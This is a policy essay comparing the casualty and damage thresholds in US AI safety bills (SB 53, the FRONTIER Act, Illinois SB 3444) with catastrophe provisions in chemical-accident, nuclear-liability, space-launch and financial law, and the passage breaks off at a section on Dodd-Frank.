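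Hashim did think the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, failures to contain a model, and the risks of AI systems that do AI research.

### Duties, powers and liability

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power depends on the same figures, and it would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim still considers the act much the stronger bill, so his objection to Anthropic's draft can't be mainly about those figures.

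SB 53 uses the same figures, and safety advocates mostly complained that its duties were weak. Amodei mentions critics who thought Anthropic had backed a watered-down law. The high threshold in SB 53 lets a company leave smaller risks out of its published plan. That is a gap, but it takes no power away from the state. Anthropic pointed out when it endorsed SB 53 that many frontier companies were already writing such plans, so few people will get angry about their exact scope.

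Illinois SB 3444, a 2026 bill that OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed, would shield frontier model developers from liability for "critical harms", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The shield would apply only if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety and transparency reports. The bill is separate from SB 315, which Illinois enacted.

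The threshold in SB 3444 works in the opposite direction from the one in SB 53, because it shields developers from liability for harms that reach it. If a developer's carelessness injured 99 people, they could sue, but not if it injured 100. Someone who thinks the SB 53 threshold is too high should therefore want the SB 3444 threshold raised, so that the shield covers fewer disasters.

| Use of the threshold | Example | Harm below the figure | Effect of lowering the figure |
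|---|---|---|---|
| Sets a company's duties | SB 53 | The company may leave the risk out of its plan | Companies must plan for more risks |
| Limits government action | Anthropic's draft | The government can't use the bill to block the model | The government can block more models |
| Limits liability | Illinois SB 3444 | Victims can sue as usual | Companies escape liability for more disasters |

A threshold can also create liability. In 2024 Anthropic proposed changes to SB 1047 in a letter to California's legislature, which Amodei says was largely his own work. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments* quotes a passage in which Anthropic asks the legislature to focus on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes" rather than on enforcement before any harm. Under that approach, a developer would face liability once harm reached the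 threshold, whereas SB 3444 would give the developer a defense at that point.

### Attacks from both sides

Critics in 2024 took a high threshold as a sign that SB 1047's drafters feared an apocalypse, but other critics in 2026 took nearly the same threshold as a sign that Anthropic cared too little about ordinary deaths. Amodei still faced both kinds of complaint in December. Safety advocates doubted that he would support strong rules, while Terry (2026) reported in the conservative National Review article *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his latest proposals had met "a chilly reception" outside his company.

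Of these critics, Merchant is the hardest for anyone making the doomer charge to explain. He thinks the AI companies stirred up much of the fear themselves, and he has no patience with the rationalists, the online community where much of the worry about extinction began. Yet he wants the government to be able to act on harms much smaller than the thresholds. So a person can want a law that covers harms as large as the thresholds, and much smaller ones, without expecting an apocalypse.

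Criticism from both sides is not evidence that the figure is right, because a threshold of 5,000 casualties would also have annoyed both Merchant and the people who want no AI law at all. It also does not answer the critics of 2024, who mostly raised a different question. Zoe Lofgren, for example, doubted that advanced models would cause mass casualties. She could hold that view and still agree with Merchant that a government with the power to block a model should not need to expect 51 casualties before doing so.

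## Catastrophe provisions in chemical safety law

Defenders of the AI thresholds can point to chemical safety law, which has made American companies plan for unlikely disasters since the 1990s. A chemical plant, for example, must model its worst accident however improbable it is. The comparison gives less support to the AI bills' figures of 50 people and $1 billion, because chemical law defines a catastrophe without a number of casualties and uses far lower numbers for accident reports.

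### Bhopal and the Clean Air Act

On the night of December 2, 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The reaction released about 40 tons of poisonous gas over the city, killing more than 2,000 people within days and thousands more later. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, which made the same chemical in Institute, West Virginia. In August 1985, a leak of other chemicals at the Institute plant sent more than 100 people to the hospital.

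Congress responded in 1986 with a law on emergency planning. It went further with section 112(r) of the Clean Air Act, part of a set of amendments that President George H. W. Bush signed in 1990 (Earthjustice, *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*). Congress ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to list at least 100 dangerous substances and named 16 of them itself, including methyl isocyanate. Plants with large amounts of a listed substance would have to assess their hazards, including "worst case accidental releases".

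No toxic release from a plant in the United States had killed people on Bhopal's scale, so Congress was relying on evidence from abroad. But that evidence was unusually direct, because an American company was handling the same chemical in the United States. Supporters of the AI bills cannot cite a comparable AI disaster.

### What counts as a catastrophic release

EPA carried out Congress's order through its Risk Management Program. The program's rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (1994), defines a catastrophic release as a "major uncontrolled emission, fire, or explosion" of a regulated substance that presents "imminent and substantial endangerment to public health and the environment". It sets no threshold for deaths or monetary damage. Taken literally, the "and" would exclude an explosion that endangered a neighborhood but not the environment,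 though a court probably wouldn't read it that way.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has a parallel rule on process safety, which Congress ordered in the same 1990 law. OSHA's definition of a catastrophic release is nearly the same as EPA's, except that the release must present "serious danger to employees in the workplace", whereas EPA's rule is mainly about people outside the facility.

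The rules apply without either agency first having to decide whether an accident was catastrophic. The definition matters mostly after an incident, because a company must investigate any incident that caused a catastrophic release or could reasonably have caused one. A vague definition is less of a problem there than in the FRONTIER Act, under which the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model based on the definition.

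Section 112(r) also has a general duty that applies to any amount of any extremely hazardous substance, listed or not. Companies must identify their hazards, run a safe plant and limit the harm from any release. According to a 1989 Senate report quoted in EPA's *Clean Air Act 112(r)*, a release that kills or seriously injures someone through poisoning, fire or explosion "would create a presumption" that the substance is extremely hazardous. California's SB 1047 had a similar catch-all clause for "other grave harms", but SB 53 has none.

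### Quantities that decide coverage

The Risk Management Program covers a plant that has more than a threshold quantity of a listed substance in one process. The list contains 77 toxic and 63 flammable substances. The threshold is 500 pounds for phosgene, 2,500 for chlorine, 5,000 for sulfur dioxide and 10,000 for methyl isocyanate. The Bhopal tank released almost nine times the threshold for methyl isocyanate.

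These quantities serve the same purpose as the threshold of 10^26 operations in the AI bills. An owner can measure them before anything goes wrong, and the cutoff is just as abrupt. A waterworks with one 2,000-pound container of chlorine is below the threshold, while a waterworks with two side by side is above it. But EPA sets a separate quantity for each substance, based on how poisonous or flammable it is and how easily it spreads, whereas a single computing threshold for all models ignores comparable differences between them.

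Even for a single substance, the right threshold depends on whom the law protects. OSHA's threshold for methyl isocyanate is 250 pounds, while EPA's is 10,000, presumably because a leak too small to threaten people outside the plant can still kill a worker nearby.

### The worst case, step by step

Every plant in the program must work out how far a disaster could reach. For a toxic gas, the calculation goes like this:

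1. Find the largest amount of the gas in any single vessel or pipe. The owner may count a written rule that keeps a tank partly empty.
2. Assume that all of it escapes at ground level in 10 minutes.
3. Allow only for passive protection, such as a surrounding wall or building. Sprinklers, alarms and remotely operated valves don't count, because they might fail.
4. Assume weather that disperses the gas badly, with a wind of 1.5 meters per second (3.4 miles per hour) and very stable air, as on a calm, clear night.
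5. Find the distance at which the gas thins out to its "toxic endpoint". For many substances, this is the concentration that nearly anyone could breathe for an hour without serious or irreversible harm.
6. Draw a circle with that radius around the release and estimate how many people live inside it.

EPA's *Offsite Consequence Analysis* (2000), a guide for warehouses, uses the example of a cylinder containing 150 pounds of sulfur dioxide. If the cylinder empties in 10 minutes, it releases 15 pounds a minute. The toxic endpoint is 0.0078 milligrams per liter of air, about three parts per million. According to EPA's tables, gas released at that rate thins to the endpoint 0.7 miles away on open ground, or 0.3 miles away where buildings or trees stir the air and dilute the gas.

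A circle with a radius of 0.7 miles covers about 1.5 square miles. If 1,000 people lived in each square mile, the warehouse's operator would report a population of about 1,500. That figure counts everyone living inside the circle, but the wind would carry the gas in one direction, so most of them would never breathe it, and many of the rest would suffer nothing worse than coughing.

The same guide gives very different distances for other containers. A 55-gallon drum holds 550 pounds of epichlorohydrin, a liquid used to make resins, but the liquid evaporates at only 1.3 pounds a minute, so the endpoint is 0.2 miles away on open ground. For a cylinder with 50 pounds of diborane, a far more poisonous gas, the endpoint is 2.5 miles away.

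The term "worst case" is slightly misleading, because the warehouse might hold 100 to 200 cylinders of sulfur dioxide, and a fire could burst many of them. EPA concedes that owners may well think of larger releases than the one it prescribes. It recommends treating credible accidents involving several vessels as "alternative scenarios", which must be more likely than the worst case and, if possible, still affect areas beyond the site. EPA accepted a somewhat less realistic scenario to keep the calculation simple and make plants comparable.

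### However unlikely it is

The owner may not discount the result on the grounds that the accident is improbable. According to the warehouse guide, the predicted frequency is "not an allowable consideration". The owner also need not identify a cause, because under the general guidance "the release is simply assumed to take place" (EPA, 1999). If engineers showed that the sulfur dioxide cylinder had a one-in-a-million chance of emptying in such weather this year, the distance would still be 0.7 miles.

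The worst case can affect a plant's ongoing legal duties even if it is extremely unlikely. The owner qualifies for the lightest of three sets of duties if the worst case would not reach any home, school, park or other public place, and the process has caused no deaths, injuries or environmental clean-up beyond the site in five years. Otherwise the owner must also run a prevention program, with hazard reviews and operating procedures.

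EPA acknowledges that the weather prescribed for the worst-case scenario is rare and seldom lasts long, and that distances beyond about 6 to 10 miles are "very coarse estimates". It urges towns not to base their emergency plans on the worst case and suggests using the alternative scenarios.

The federal government calls these exercises "hypothetical chemical accidents" in the regulations that restrict access to their results. Zoe Lofgren used the same adjective to criticize SB 1047, writing that it was skewed toward hypothetical risks. Lawmakers can evidently write a law about hypothetical disasters without expecting them to happen. Lofgren could reply that a full tank of chlorine is not hypothetical, whereas in 2024 it was unclear whether any model had the abilities that SB 1047 was about. That is a good reply, and answering it would require evidence about current models.

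### The lower figures for accident reports

In the 1990 amendments, Congress also created the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents but doesn't issue fines. The board's guidance quotes legislative history about accidents that cause "death, serious injury, or substantial property damage". Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting of Accidental Releases* (2020), a company must report a release, normally within eight hours, if it kills one person, puts one person in the hospital as an inpatient or does at least $1 million of property damage.

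That rule defines property damage as damage to tangible property, including "loss of use". SB 53 also counts intangible property but doesn't mention loss of use, which is partly why it is hard to decide whether a hospital's canceled operations count toward the $1 billion threshold.

The European Union's Seveso III Directive, which takes its name from an Italian town that a cloud of dioxin contaminated in 1976, defines a major accident in words, much as EPA does. The numbers are in an annex, *Criteria for the notification of a major accident to the Commission*, which determines when a national government must tell the European Commission about an accident. Any of these is enough:

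- one death;
- six people injured on the site, or one person off it, who spend at least 24 hours in the hospital;
- damage of at least €2 million on the site or €500,000 outside it;
- a nearby home left unusable;
- an evacuation of more than two hours that adds up to at least 500 person-hours;
- a fire, explosion or leak involving at least 5 percent of the quantity that brings a site under the directive's stricter duties.

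Under the annex, an evacuation of 200 people for three hours (600 person-hours) counts as reportable, but an evacuation of 1,000 people for one hour doesn't. The annex also covers long-term damage to land and water, loss of water or power supplies, and effects in another country. Governments should report near misses too, if engineers could learn from them.

| Rule | What happens at the threshold | People | Property |
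|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Safety Board | Company reports, normally within 8 hours | 1 death or hospital admission | $1 million |
| Seveso III annex | Government notifies the European Commission | 1 death, or 1 to 6 people in the hospital | €500,000 off site, €2 million on site |
| SB 53, incident reports | Company reports within 15 days | 1 death or injury, if it comes from loss of control or stolen weights | No separate figure |
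| SB 53, catastrophic risk | Large developer must assess and plan | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |

The top row's thresholds are 50 times as high as the bottom row's for casualties and 1,000 times as high for damage, but the two rows aren't directly comparable. SB 53's high threshold is for risks that a company must plan for, while the Board's figures are for accidents that have already happened. The fair comparison is with SB 53's incident reports. California's reporting rule is weak because it covers injuries only if they come about in one of a few ways. The developer in the earlier example of the hospital attack might not have to report 12 serious injuries, but a plant whose chemical release put 12 people in the hospital would have to report it the same day.

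### The American rules in 2026

EPA is trying to cut the program back with *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal published on February 24. It would remove or weaken many of the duties EPA added in 2024, including outside audits after accidents and studies of safer technology. EPA expects the changes to save companies roughly $240 million a year. EPA does not list the worst-case scenario among the changes. In *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule before the end of the year. Earthjustice still described the plan as a proposal in late September.

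EPA wants to remove burdens where no "specific data" show that the rules reduce accidents. Such data are hard to get even in an industry with thousands of recorded accidents, and they barely exist for frontier AI models. A legislature that applied the same test to SB 53 would probably have to repeal most of it, though that may reflect a flaw in the test rather than in the law.

*Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has asked Congress to abolish the Chemical Safety Board (CSB). On its website, the CSB describes prompt accident reporting as a current requirement.

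### Size, route, likelihood and consequence

Chemical safety law's lack of a catastrophic-harm threshold supports people who think the AI thresholds are too high more than it supports the thresholds' defenders. A plant must plan for a release that could seriously injure a single neighbor, and its owner can't avoid this duty by showing that at most 40 people would be hurt.

The Risk Management Program is narrower than the AI definitions in that it covers only listed substances escaping into the air from a fixed site, and leaves out transport. Within those limits it is wider, because it applies whatever the cause, whether a rusty valve, a careless worker or a flood. The routes listed in the AI definitions mostly leave out plain accidents, which are the main subject of chemical law.

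SB 53 is milder than EPA's rule in how it treats likelihood, because it covers only foreseeable and material risks. Critics would surely have called it a doomer rule if California had copied EPA's approach. Developers would then have to assume that a skilled attacker had their most capable model, with its filters and monitoring switched off, and estimate the damage regardless of how likely this was.

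Congress told EPA to consider the likelihood of accidental releases when it chose which substances to list. Probability therefore affects which substances are covered, but not the calculation a plant owner then does. The drafters of the AI bills used no similar procedure to choose the routes to harm they listed.

Chemical law imposes heavier duties than SB 53 does. A plant subject to the upper two sets of duties must inspect and maintain its equipment, train its workers and prepare for emergencies. SB 53 mostly requires a large developer to write its own plan and follow it. But neither law sets a maximum level of risk. A plant whose worst-case accident would reach 100,000 people may keep operating, just as a developer may release a model after recording an alarming assessment of it.

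The government can intervene more easily at a chemical plant than it could under Anthropic's draft bill. If there "may be" an imminent and substantial danger from an actual or threatened release, EPA can go to court or, after notifying the state, issue an order itself. It doesn't have to expect any particular number of casualties. Anthony Cimino of Anthropic compared the draft's court procedure to the way the government handles urgent chemical risks, but the comparison fits only EPA's option of going to court.

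### Where the analogy fails

EPA can list sulfur dioxide because its composition and its effects on the lungs are well understood, and its toxicity doesn't change from year to year. An AI model's abilities are harder to establish, and they can change after release if someone trains it further or connects it to new tools. There is also no accepted way to estimate a number of deaths from a model's score on a biology test.

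The contents of the tank also limit the damage, since a 150-pound cylinder can release only 150 pounds. A stolen model has no such limit, because the thief can copy it and use it again. This makes a worst case for AI almost impossible to calculate, and a company that tried might end up describing the extinction scenarios that the bills' drafters left out. A casualty threshold avoids this problem because a developer has to decide only whether a model could contribute to harm above a certain size.

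Chemical regulators can also draw on a long record of accidents. According to Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes EPA's cuts, companies have reported more than 2,800 incidents at covered plants since 2004, with 113 deaths, 20,150 people injured or needing immediate medical care, and $6.74 billion in property damage, or about $2.4 million per incident. The deaths over more than two decades total only a little over twice SB 53's casualty threshold for one incident, and the property damage is less than seven times its dollar threshold. Very large accidents are rare even in an industry widely seen as dangerous. The 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, which killed 15 people and injured about 180, would exceed SB 53's casualty threshold if at least 36 of the injuries were serious.

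Known chemical hazards can also go uncontrolled. In May 2026 a tank that could hold 900,000 gallons of chemicals collapsed at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, killing 11 workers. ABC7's *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026) reports that a contractor had judged the tank "not fit for continued service" 10 months earlier. The collapse was one of the deadliest American workplace disasters in recent decades, but its death toll was about a fifth of the number of deaths that would alone meet SB 53's casualty figure.

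The list of substances is also incomplete. In 2013 ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertilizer depot in West, Texas, killing 15 people and injuring more than 200. The Risk Management Program covered the depot because of its ammonia, but ammonium nitrate wasn't on EPA's list, so the owner's worst-case scenario did not have to include it. Regulators missed a common fertilizer with a long history of explosions, and drafters of AI bills, who have no comparable record to work from, could easily choose the wrong routes to catastrophe. Legislators have sometimes legislated without such a record, most famously on nuclear power.

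## Catastrophe provisions in nuclear law

The Price-Anderson Act became law on September 2, 1957, before any full-scale nuclear power plant had opened in the United States. It settled who would pay, and up to what amount, if a reactor accident hurt people or damaged property outside the plant. Congress had no such accident to study, but insurers had refused to take on the whole risk, and a government report had estimated that the worst accident could kill up to 3,400 people.

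### Why insurers would not cover reactors

Until 1954 the federal government owned all U.S. nuclear facilities and in effect insured itself. That year's Atomic Energy Act let private companies own reactors. Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic division, warned Congress that an accident could cost more than the assets of any contractor or insurer. *Controlling the Atom*, a history by George Mazuzan and J. Samuel Walker, describes the three years of bargaining that followed.

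The insurers had no record of reactor accidents on which to base a premium, and the possible loss was larger than any they knew from other industries. In 1956 they formed three pools that together could provide about $60 million of cover per plant, four times the most they had ever offered another industry. The utilities wanted more cover. Consolidated Edison of New York said it would build its reactor but not fuel it, and McCune testified in 1957 that General Electric would stop work on the Dresden plant in Illinois if Congress didn't act.

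The act capped the industry's liability at about $560 million per accident, made up of the private insurance and up to $500 million from the government. James Ramey, a congressional staff director, had suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had asked for unlimited government coverage because it thought no figure had a sound basis. Senator Clinton Anderson replied that Congress would not pass "a blank check".

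Ramey chose his number with votes and budgets in mind, and it is at least as arbitrary as California's 50-casualty threshold. A round figure in a catastrophe law is therefore poor evidence of how frightened its drafters were.

### What WASH-740 assumed and found

Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy also wanted to know how bad an accident could be. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory answered in March 1957 with the Atomic Energy Commission report *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually known by its document number, WASH-740. WASH-740 assumed a reactor that produced 500 megawatts of heat, was about 30 miles from a major city, and had run for 180 days, long enough to build up nearly its full stock of radioactive waste products.

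The scientists considered three accidents:

- The core releases its radioactive products, but the containment building holds them. Injuries to the public are unlikely, and the costs come from evacuation and from land that people can't use.
- The most volatile products escape, with 1 percent of the strontium. Between 2 and 900 people die, and between 10 and 13,000 are injured.
- Half of all the products escape. Between zero and 3,400 people die, up to 43,000 are injured, and property damage is between $500,000 and $7 billion.

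The ranges are wide because the same release could kill thousands of people or nobody, depending heavily on the weather and the size of the particles.

There was much less evidence for estimating the probability. Many experts refused to give a number. Those who did put the chance of a major release beyond the containment at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion per reactor per year. For a $7 billion loss, that range gives an expected annual loss of between $70,000 and $7 per reactor.

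WASH-740, the Atomic Energy Commission's 1957 study of reactor accidents, used its most pessimistic estimate of accident likelihood to calculate the risk from 100 reactors. At that rate, there would be one accident every thousand years on average. If each accident killed 3,000 people, that would average three deaths a year. With some 170 million Americans at the time, each person's annual risk was roughly 1 in 50 million, compared with about 1 in 5,000 for dying in a car accident.

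The report did not change the cap. In May 1956 Willard Libby, one of the atomic energy commissioners, estimated the worst property damage from a mid-sized reactor at $200 million. A month later the Commission estimated $900 million for a larger reactor, already more than the bill would cover. The Brookhaven scientists then estimated $7 billion for a reactor smaller than the Commission's. If they were right, the act guaranteed victims of the worst accident about 8 cents on the dollar, and anything more depended on a later vote in Congress.

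Representative Chet Holifield used the report to argue against the bill. He supported nuclear power but wanted reactors on isolated sites, and he had told colleagues in 1956 that they were taking "blind risks with human lives". According to Mazuzan, the House had trouble keeping a quorum during the debate and then passed the bill easily on a voice vote.

### The layers of cover today

The private insurance is now far larger, and for big reactors an industry fund has replaced the government's $500 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how the cover works after an accident:

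1. The plant's own insurance pays the first $500 million.
2. The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the rest equally, up to about $158 million per reactor.
3. If that isn't enough, each owner pays a surcharge of up to 5 percent, which brings the total to about $16.3 billion.
4. The industry's liability ends there, and Congress decides what else to do.

An accident that did $10 billion of damage would use up the plant's insurance and leave reactor owners to pay $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so they would need five annual payments. An accident that did $40 billion of damage would leave nearly $24 billion for Congress to address. The statute, as reproduced in OpenJurist's *Indemnification and limitation of liability*, commits Congress to do whatever it finds necessary for "full and prompt compensation",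 but the statute doesn't provide the money.

The insurance is cheap. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium in 2025 at about $1.5 million per site. The largest payout so far, about $71 million, followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, and no accident has drawn on the second layer. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme by 40 years, so it will cover reactors licensed up to the end of 2065.

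### When an accident becomes "extraordinary"

The closest parallel in nuclear law to the AI bills' catastrophic-harm threshold is the "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which Congress added in 1966. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now decides whether an accident qualifies. The accident must meet both parts of the criteria in eCFR's *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences*.

The first part requires a substantial release. It is enough that one person outside the plant might receive a radiation dose of more than 20 rems to the whole body, or that the accident contaminates 100 square meters of land beyond a set level. (The average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from all sources.)

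The second part requires substantial harm outside the plant, which means any of the following:

- five or more people die or go to the hospital within 30 days, with clinical evidence of injury;
- one person suffers at least $2.5 million of damage, or everyone together suffers at least $5 million;
- at least 50 people each suffer $5,000 of damage or more, and the total is at least $1 million.

If the NRC finds that an accident meets both parts, the operator can no longer defend itself by arguing that it took proper care or that the victim was partly to blame. It also can't argue that a victim sued too late, provided the victim sued within three years of being able to discover the injury and its cause. Victims must still prove that they were harmed, that the accident caused the harm, and how much they lost.

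SB 53's figures are about ten times as high as the nuclear test's for casualties and 200 times as high for total damage. The nuclear test also counts losses that SB 53 probably leaves out, including loss of use and the cost of protective measures such as evacuation. It treats "one or more related happenings" as one event, while SB 53 leaves open whether related happenings count as one.

Three Mile Island did not qualify as an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. The evacuation was expensive, but the highest likely dose to anyone outside the plant was about 0.1 rem, far below the 20 rem that the first part of the test requires. Residents and two advocacy groups asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to change the criteria. It proposed three alternatives in 1985 and dropped them all 15 years later. In *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000), the commission explained that Congress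 had wanted both parts and had known that the test would be hard to apply. Insurers still paid $71 million, because the threshold only determines how easy it is to sue.

The dollar amounts in the test date from 1968. Five million dollars then would be well over $40 million now, so inflation has made the test much easier to meet, though no one decided that it should be. Inflation will also reduce the real value of SB 53's $1 billion threshold.

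The NRC also warns in its rule that the radiation figures are for administrative use only and are not meant to mark the level at which anyone is likely to be hurt. A critic who reads the number in a statute as its drafters' estimate of danger may be making the mistake the NRC was trying to prevent.

### From the size of a disaster to its probability

WASH-740 caused trouble for the Atomic Energy Commission, which had commissioned it. Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021) describes it as the favorite reading of antinuclear critics, and a later chair of the Commission called it an "albatross around our necks". A 1965 update, which the Commission didn't publish, was meant to help but produced worse figures because reactors had grown. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives those figures as 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion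 of damage.

The Commission needed a believable probability of a major accident, and its first attempts to get one failed. One contractor estimated that such an accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year among 1,000 reactors. Another method gave odds so small that the Commission's staff considered them useless. General Electric claimed that the odds of a reactor failing to shut down when it should were less than 1 in 400 trillion, while experts in three countries put them between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

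In 1972 the Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, to try again with fault trees. A fault tree breaks an accident into the smaller failures that would have to happen first, and analysts combine their probabilities. Suppose a reactor overheats only if two pumps fail, and each fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 1 time in 10,000. But if a fire that disables both pumps happens 1 time in 1,000, the real figure is about 1 in 900, so leaving out that one shared cause understates the risk by a factor of 11.

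According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) summary of Rasmussen's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, other kinds of disaster were about 10,000 times as likely as 100 nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. Critics attacked the study's data and comparisons so fiercely that the NRC partly disowned it in January 1979. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later, and Wellock credits the study with having identified key weaknesses behind it. The study's overall odds may have been unreliable, but tracing how a reactor could fail was still valuable.

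In 1986 the NRC used this kind of analysis to say how safe is safe enough. Its policy statement set two numerical targets for people who live near a plant:

- A reactor accident should add no more than one-tenth of 1 percent to a neighbor's risk of dying in an accident. Americans' risk of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the limit is about 1 in 2 million.
- The plant should add no more than one-tenth of 1 percent to the risk of dying of cancer. That risk was about 2 in 1,000 a year, so the limit is about 1 in 500,000.

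The statement also proposed a guideline that a large release should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. These are goals for the regulator, and a plant doesn't break the law by missing one. They also limit the risk to each person nearby rather than the total harm, so a plant near a city can meet the same targets as one in the desert, even though an accident near the city could kill many more people.

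On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. In one, he accused the NRC of guarding against remote risks without enough regard for the cost. The order set an 18-month limit for deciding on a new reactor and required the NRC to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026. The following month, Trump removed Commissioner Christopher Hanson. The May order did not change the 1986 goals, and the test for an extraordinary nuclear occurrence was still the same in August 2026. But the order required the NRC to reconsider its assumption that every dose of radiation, however small, adds to the risk of cancer. If the NRC drops that assumption, the calculated cancer risk from a plant could fall without any change to the plant.

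Space law uses probability to decide how much insurance a company must buy. Under the U.S. Code's *Acquiring United States Government property and services* and the sections that follow it, a company that launches a rocket must be able to pay for the "maximum probable loss", up to $500 million for harm to outsiders and $100 million for damage to government property. Despite the word "probable", the Federal Aviation Administration's rules count harm to outsiders if its chance is at least 1 in 10 million, and damage to government property if its chance is at least 1 in 100,000. For losses above the insurance, the law has provided for the government to pay up to another $1.5 billion, in 1989 dollars, if Congress approves the money.

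### Nuclear and space rules beside SB 53

| Rule | Size of harm | Cause | Likelihood | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson cap | About $16.3 billion | Nuclear accident | Not considered | Industry's liability ends |
| Extraordinary nuclear occurrence | 5 deaths or hospital cases, or $5 million in total, among other tests | Substantial release of radiation | Harm has happened or probably will | Operator loses defenses |
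| 1986 safety goals | Death of one neighbor | Reactor accident or operation | About 1 in 2 million a year (accident), 1 in 500,000 (cancer) | Guides the regulator |
| Maximum probable loss | Insurance up to $500 million for outsiders | Licensed launch or reentry | At least 1 in 10 million for outsiders | Company must be able to pay |
| SB 53 | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion | Listed routes | "Foreseeable and material" | Large developer must assess and plan |

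Nuclear law uses separate figures to cap an operator's liability, to decide when victims can sue more easily, and to set how safe a reactor should be. The AI bills use fewer definitions. The FRONTIER Act applies a single one to company plans, emergency suspensions and limits on state law, which may explain why people who agree about one of those uses disagree about the figures.

The AI definitions are weakest by comparison in how they handle likelihood. The rocket rules show that a legal cutoff can be both numerical and extremely low, but copying them would be hard because nobody has a method for AI that reliably distinguishes a risk of 1 in 10 million from one of 1 in 1,000. Reactor experts couldn't make that distinction for reactors in 1957 either, and the NRC adopted numerical goals only after nearly 30 more years and a great deal of operating experience.

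### Legislating before the first disaster

Defenders of the AI bills can cite Price-Anderson as a precedent for acting early, and two accidents soon supported Congress's caution. On September 29, 1957, four weeks after the act became law, a tank of nuclear waste exploded at a Soviet plutonium works near Kyshtym. On October 10 a reactor at Windscale in England caught fire and spread radioactive iodine over nearby farms. Both sites made material for weapons, so neither accident was quite the kind Congress had in mind. But the safety record since 1942, which WASH-740 had described as "remarkable" in March, gave little indication that either accident was coming.

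The Atomic Energy Commission, General Electric and the utilities pressed hardest for this law, and they wanted to build reactors as fast as they could. The precedent therefore also counts against the idea that only pessimists write laws about catastrophe.

Critics have two good replies. First, Congress in 1957 knew what was inside a reactor and roughly what it would do to people, and it had a published estimate, with stated assumptions, that opponents like Holifield could use. California passed SB 53 without a comparable estimate of deaths or damage. Second, the nuclear companies were asking for protection from lawsuits, which SB 53 doesn't offer. In that respect Price-Anderson looks more like the proposed liability shield in Illinois, except that Price-Anderson guarantees victims a large fund.

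Congress set conditions in return. Senator Anderson's amendments to the 1957 bill required an expert committee to review every power reactor, and they made publication of its reports and public hearings compulsory. The Commission disliked the amendments but accepted them to get the insurance. SB 53's publication rules have a similar purpose, but frontier developers received much less in exchange.

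### Subsidized risk and heavy regulation

Critics of the liability cap call it a subsidy because operators don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. The Congressional Research Service compares the cap with the damage from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, where three reactors released radiation and damage to the public has exceeded $90 billion. A similar accident in the United States would have a combined liability limit of $47.8 billion, leaving more than $42 billion uncovered.

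The size of the subsidy depends on the probability of such an accident. Suppose one reactor could cause a $100 billion accident, with about $84 billion of that above the cap. If the chance is 1 in 100,000 a year, the expected uncovered loss is about $840,000 a year, more than half the average site's insurance premium. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, it is $8,400 a year.

Supporters answer that victims get a secure source of money, which they might not get by suing a bankrupt utility. The Department of Energy (2023) says its own version, which covers the contractors who run its nuclear sites, protects the public and has no adequate alternative. The shared fund also gives every owner a reason to care how the others run their plants, since each could owe $166 million per reactor for somebody else's accident. AI developers have no comparable reason to worry about a careless rival, and SB 53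 doesn't require insurance.

Other critics draw the opposite lesson, that fear of rare accidents held back a useful industry. According to Trump's order on the NRC, companies completed 133 reactors that the government authorized between 1954 and 1978, but only two authorized since then have entered commercial operation. Regulation was surely part of the reason, along with high interest rates, slower growth in electricity demand and badly managed construction. Building fewer reactors led to deaths from air pollution, because coal plants ran instead.

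The burden these critics have in mind comes from licensing, not Price-Anderson. A reactor needs a license before anyone can build or run it, whereas a company can release a frontier model in California without asking permission. Still, nuclear history gives some support to the fear that a modest law will lead to more rules. Wellock reports that the Commission's draft list of design criteria grew from about two dozen in 1965 to 70 in 1967. Regulators had good reason to add criteria, because experts had realized in the meantime that the core of a large reactor might melt through its containment. Critics of AI regulation can expect each new discovery about the technology to add rules in the same way, and they would have to argue about whether each addition is worth its cost.

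## Catastrophe provisions in financial and terrorism-insurance law

In 2016 a federal judge threw out a regulator's decision about the insurer MetLife, partly because the regulator had assumed that MetLife might collapse without estimating how likely that was. This is probably the closest an American case has come to testing whether a catastrophe rule must take account of probability. The regulator had acted under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed and helped turn a slump in American housing into a worldwide financial crisis.

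### Which companies Dodd-Frank covers

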